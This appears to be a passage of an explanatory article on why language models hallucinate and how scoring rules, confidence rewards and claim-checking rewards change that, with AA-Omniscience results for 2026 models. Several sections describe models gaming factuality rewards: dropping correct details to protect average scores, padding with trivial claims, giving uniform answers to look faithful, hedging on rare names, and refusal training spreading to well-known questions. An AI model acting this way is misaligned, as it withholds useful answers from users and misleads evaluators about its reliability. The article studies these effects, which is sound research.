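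Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, declining is never the best choice, however little information the model has. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One declines the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The guesser wins by 64 to 60, although it has also made 36 false statements.

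Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Adding one more test for hallucination would do little to change this, because a model that declines to guess would still lose points on nearly every major test. By contrast, a single extra test can stop a model from opening too many answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests.

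Their proposal is to change the scoring of the existing tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive, and answering is better than declining, only if *p* is greater than the stated threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the expected score is 4*p* − 3. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance scores −0.6. In the example above, the model that declines still scores 60, while the model that guesses falls to 64 − 3 × 36 = −44. A threshold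 of 0 gives the usual scoring, and a threshold of 0.9 sets the penalty at 9.

Some exams for people penalize wrong answers or used to, including several Indian entrance exams, the competitions of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also built hallucination tests with such penalties, but mostly without telling the model what the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues object that no single model can then be best, because a higher penalty favors a model that abstains more often. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it abstains.

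A model has *behavioural calibration* if, at every threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and otherwise declines. Evaluators can check this by running the same test at several thresholds. At 0.9, for example, no more than about 10% of the answers it gives should be wrong. Evaluators don't need the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and they don't need access to its probabilities.

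Kalai and colleagues concede that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since the right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer would harm a particular user. They also point out that web search does not remove the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

The scoring rule can only change what a model does with its confidence. The model in the earlier example gets six of ten birth dates right and gives every answer 60% confidence. At a threshold of 0.75, its best policy is to decline all ten questions. It then makes no errors, but it also withholds six right answers.

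### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can also have the model attach a confidence to each answer and reward it for getting both right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward of this kind. If *q* is the confidence the model states, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

> reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². It is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, so overstating confidence lowers the expected reward. A model with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.09 on average if it states 30%, but −0.27 if it states 90%. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², so the answer most likely to be right also gives the highest expected reward.

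This reward favours discrimination as well as calibration. The model that gives 60% to all ten of its answers earns an average of 0.36. The other model in the example also gets six of ten right, but it gives 80% to five answers and 40% to the rest, so it earns an average of (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.40. Training can therefore raise the reward by making a model's confidence more informative, although the reward doesn't supply the information needed to do this.

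Unlike under threshold scoring, a model never benefits from declining to answer under this rule, because *p*² cannot be negative. A model with no information about a birthday would give a date and state a confidence of 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues use a nearly identical case to show how unnatural such statements sound. Someone still has to decide what confidence is too low for an answer to be useful, or how to express the number in ordinary words.

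### Rewards for checked claims

A biography has no answer key, so to reward its accuracy, a developer can have software split the text into claims, search for evidence on each one and score each claim on that evidence. Yona and colleagues trace training that penalizes false output back to works including *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Kalai and colleagues note that several kinds of training on feedback have reduced errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

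The choice of reward matters a lot for long texts. Suppose a model could include four claims about Vasslund, with independent probabilities of 99%, 95%, 80% and 60% of being true. The illustration below compares three possible rewards.

| Reward | All four claims | Surest three | Surest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
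| +1 for each true claim, −3 for each false one | 1.36 | 1.96 | 0.96 |

Under the first two rewards, the model does best by writing a biography with one claim. The last reward applies threshold scoring at 0.75 to each claim separately, so the model does best by keeping the claim with an 80% chance of being correct and dropping the one with a 60% chance.

Models respond to this incentive. When Kang and colleagues trained a model with rewards for accurate facts, the improvement often came from giving less detail. This is a real improvement when the model leaves out something false, such as an invented dog in a description of a puppet show, but it counts as gaming when the model leaves out a correct birth year to protect its average score.

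Adding up points for claims encourages the opposite behavior, padding a text with safe statements. "Vasslund was a person" would earn almost as much as her place of birth. To discourage this, a developer can weight each claim by how much it narrows the possibilities, as in the work on coarser answers, or reward relevance separately.

The software that checks the claims makes mistakes too. Suppose it wrongly accepts 12% of false claims and wrongly rejects 12% of true ones, with +1 for acceptance and −3 for rejection. A true claim then scores 0.52 on average and a false one −2.52, so stating a claim raises the expected score only if the model is more than 83% confident, compared with 75% if the software made no mistakes. If the software rejects a quarter of true claims of some kind, those claims score zero on average, and the model does best by leaving out every claim of that kind.

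This is most likely to happen with obscure facts, because few texts contain them, which also makes them hard to learn. If the only page about Vasslund is hard to find, a search will find no support even for her real birthplace, and training will teach the model to omit it. A developer can reduce the problem by treating "no evidence found" differently from "contradicted by evidence", but then the model may lose no points for inventing details that no source mentions.

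Rewards can also affect a model's behavior beyond the questions used in training. According to Yona and colleagues, tuning a model to refuse questions about rare subjects often makes it evasive about well-known ones too, or less helpful with reasoning, programming and creative writing. They recommend that researchers measure these losses whenever they report fewer hallucinations.

### The cost of withholding answers

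Yona and colleagues write that developers have reduced factual errors mostly by extending the *knowledge boundary*, the line between facts a model has stored and facts it has not. They conjecture that models may be inherently limited in their ability to recognize which side of that line a question falls on.

Their simulation shows how many right answers a model would have to withhold to meet such a limit. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. They generated 25,000 confidence scores in two overlapping groups, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, then adjusted the scores until the model was almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration could not be the cause of the loss. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range in published results, the model still lost about 28% of its right answers. The loss fell below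 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers about 41% of the questions, 36% correctly and 5% wrongly, so roughly one in eight of its answers is wrong. To bring errors down to 5% of the answers it gives, the model would have to withhold far more of its right answers, about 97% under the distributions that Yona and colleagues specify. This figure depends heavily on how right and wrong answers overlap near full confidence.

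They support the conjecture with results from real models. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors. The models that made few errors often declined to answer, and none of them had high accuracy. They also cite work by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess when they had broken instructions. The models learned to confess deliberate violations but not hallucinations, as one would expect if they had no reliable internal sign of the error.

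Several studies found that models that reason before answering hallucinate more and decline to answer less often, perhaps because training rewards them for reaching an answer. But in Fan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it.

A critic could reply that the model contains the information and researchers need better probes to read it. Yona and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that one representation of truth covers every rare fact. Errors that resemble recall, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, give their doubt some support. The simulation does not test this conjecture because it assumes that AUROC stays at its current level, and the AUROC of published methods is not an upper limit on what training could achieve.

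### Hedging that follows the model's confidence

Yona and colleagues propose that the model keep uncertain answers but word them as uncertain. Suppose it has 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right. Declining to give any of them would avoid about 40 errors but lose about 60 right answers. If the model instead writes "probably" in front of each one, the reader still gets the right answers and is warned that any of the 100 could be wrong.

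They call this *faithful uncertainty* and measure it by comparing two numbers. A model's confidence in a claim is the share of its repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. The *decisiveness* of the wording is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, as estimated by a language model. For a text with several claims,

> faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

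If six of ten answers name Gävle as Vasslund's birthplace and four name Malmö, the confidence in Gävle is 0.6. The statement "she was born in Gävle" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is about 0.6. If readers take "she was probably born in Gävle" to mean a 70% chance, its faithfulness is 0.9.

A model that always sounds certain would score about 0.5 when scores are averaged evenly over all levels of confidence. Yona and colleagues report that state-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so readers can learn little about a model's confidence from its wording. Adding the same hedge to every answer would not solve this, because it would not help readers find the errors.

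This goal is attractive because it requires a measure only of how consistently the model would repeat a claim, not of whether the claim is true. This is also its main weakness, because training can raise the score by making the answers more uniform instead of adding hedges. A model trained on preferences may answer "Gävle" every time although its evidence is divided between two towns. Its confidence by this measure is then 1, and a flat statement counts as perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues recognize that post-training damages the signal, and list preserving it as an open problem. They call errors that a model makes consistently "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can correct. Gemma's 20 identical answers about where Jomo Kenyatta died would count as honest mistakes.

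A model can also learn to hedge without tying its hedges to the facts it has stored. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might hedge whenever a prompt contains a rare name. Those hedges would look well placed on most tests, because errors are more common with rare names, but they would not reflect what the model has stored about the person. Fixed training examples make this worse when they add "I'm not sure" to a fact the model has stored or omit it from one it hasn't, because they teach the model to use the phrase regardless of what it has stored. The right examples also change as the model changes, so a fixed set becomes outdated.

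One commercial objection to hedging is that users may prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be limited to one date or one line of code. They also propose that models use their uncertainty to decide when to search the web, since current search agents often look up facts they could have recalled. Neither use reduces the number of hallucinations as ordinarily defined. A wrong birthplace is still wrong with "probably" in front of it, and the hedge helps only readers who notice it.

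### Current models on AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong guesses. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to the company, the current version has 3,000 questions with open answers.

The test has three measures. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is threshold scoring with *t* = 0.5. The *hallucination rate* is

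> wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. People often misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong.

At the launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported four positive scores among 40 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13. A year later, scores are far higher, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) has made the test harder. For version 1.1, in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and corrected ambiguous ones.

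In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Subtracting the score from the accuracy shows that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate was about 57%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) has enough figures to calculate the same shares for three other models. The last two columns apply higher thresholds to the same answers, with penalties of 3 and 9 points.

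| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score (*t* = 0.5) | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

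Most of these shares are calculated from rounded figures, so they could be off by about a point, and the scores at *t* = 0.9 could be off by ten points or more.

The two Claude models differ as Yona and colleagues would predict. Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors than Opus 5.5 because it has more of the answers, but when it lacks one, it guesses at least as often. The Gemini models have fewer of the answers but keep their error rate low by usually declining or answering only in part when they would otherwise be wrong. About 7% of Carbon's full answers are wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable's.

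The best model depends on the penalty. Fable is clearly ahead at a threshold of 0.5, about level with both Gemini models at 0.75, and well behind them at 0.9. But the models' instructions did not set a threshold of 0.75 or 0.9, and Fable might decline to answer more often if they did. Kalai and colleagues want to remove this difficulty by stating the threshold.

A low hallucination rate means little without the accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero. Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%.

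The hallucination rate can penalize a right answer. Artificial Analysis includes this test in its overall index of model quality, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for the hallucination rate. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable correctly answered one that it now declines. Its accuracy would rise by one point, but its hallucination rate would rise by almost three, from 12/21 to 12/20. The index would gain 0.10 points from the first change and lose 0.14 from the second. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because it would rise by one point.

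The questions are difficult and models must answer them from memory, so the error rates do not apply to everyday use. Models do not appear to have gained much by memorizing the published questions, because scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models and almost the same average.

### Whether Gemini gives up right answers

If Yona and colleagues are right about how well models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, a model can't reach Carbon's hallucination rate without withholding many right answers. The published figures don't show whether Carbon withholds them. It gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 37% of the questions, and it may have had the right answer to half of those or to none.

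The most informative extra figure would be Carbon's accuracy on the same questions when it has to answer all of them. Treating the choice to answer or decline as a confidence score with only two values, its AUROC is

> (1 + *R* − *W*)/2

where *R* is the share of its right answers that the model gives when it may decline, and *W* is the share of its wrong answers that it still gives. If Carbon got 60% right when forced to answer, it would be giving up only 3% of its right answers, and the AUROC would be about 0.93. That is well above the range that Yona and colleagues found, and would count strongly against their conjecture. If it got 80% right, it would be giving up 28% of its right answers, with an AUROC of about 0.75, and the trade-off would be much as they describe. At 70%, it would give up 17%, with an AUROC of 0.84.

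Results at different reasoning settings would also help. The company's page lists a hallucination rate for Carbon of 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high reasoning. If Carbon's accuracy at the medium setting is close to 58%, it achieves the lower rate with almost no loss of right answers. If its accuracy is closer to Argon's 48%, it avoids two or three wrong answers in every 100 questions but gives up about ten right ones. This comparison would still be imperfect, because more reasoning may help a model recall facts as well as make it more likely to answer. A cleaner test would keep the reasoning setting fixed, vary the stated threshold and plot right answers against wrong ones, as Yona and colleagues also recommend for reporting such results.

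Results from an earlier pair of Google models suggest that a model can give far fewer wrong answers while losing few right ones. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the net score rose from 16 to 33. Wrong answers therefore fell by about 45%, from about 40% of all questions to 22%, while right answers fell by one point. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, a model that gave up so few right answers would have avoided only about 14% of its errors.

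But the newer model may also have stored more facts. If it had stored the answers to several more questions but declined others that it could have answered, the two changes would cancel out in the accuracy figure. Artificial Analysis could check this by publishing results for each question and counting those that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly and its successor declined.
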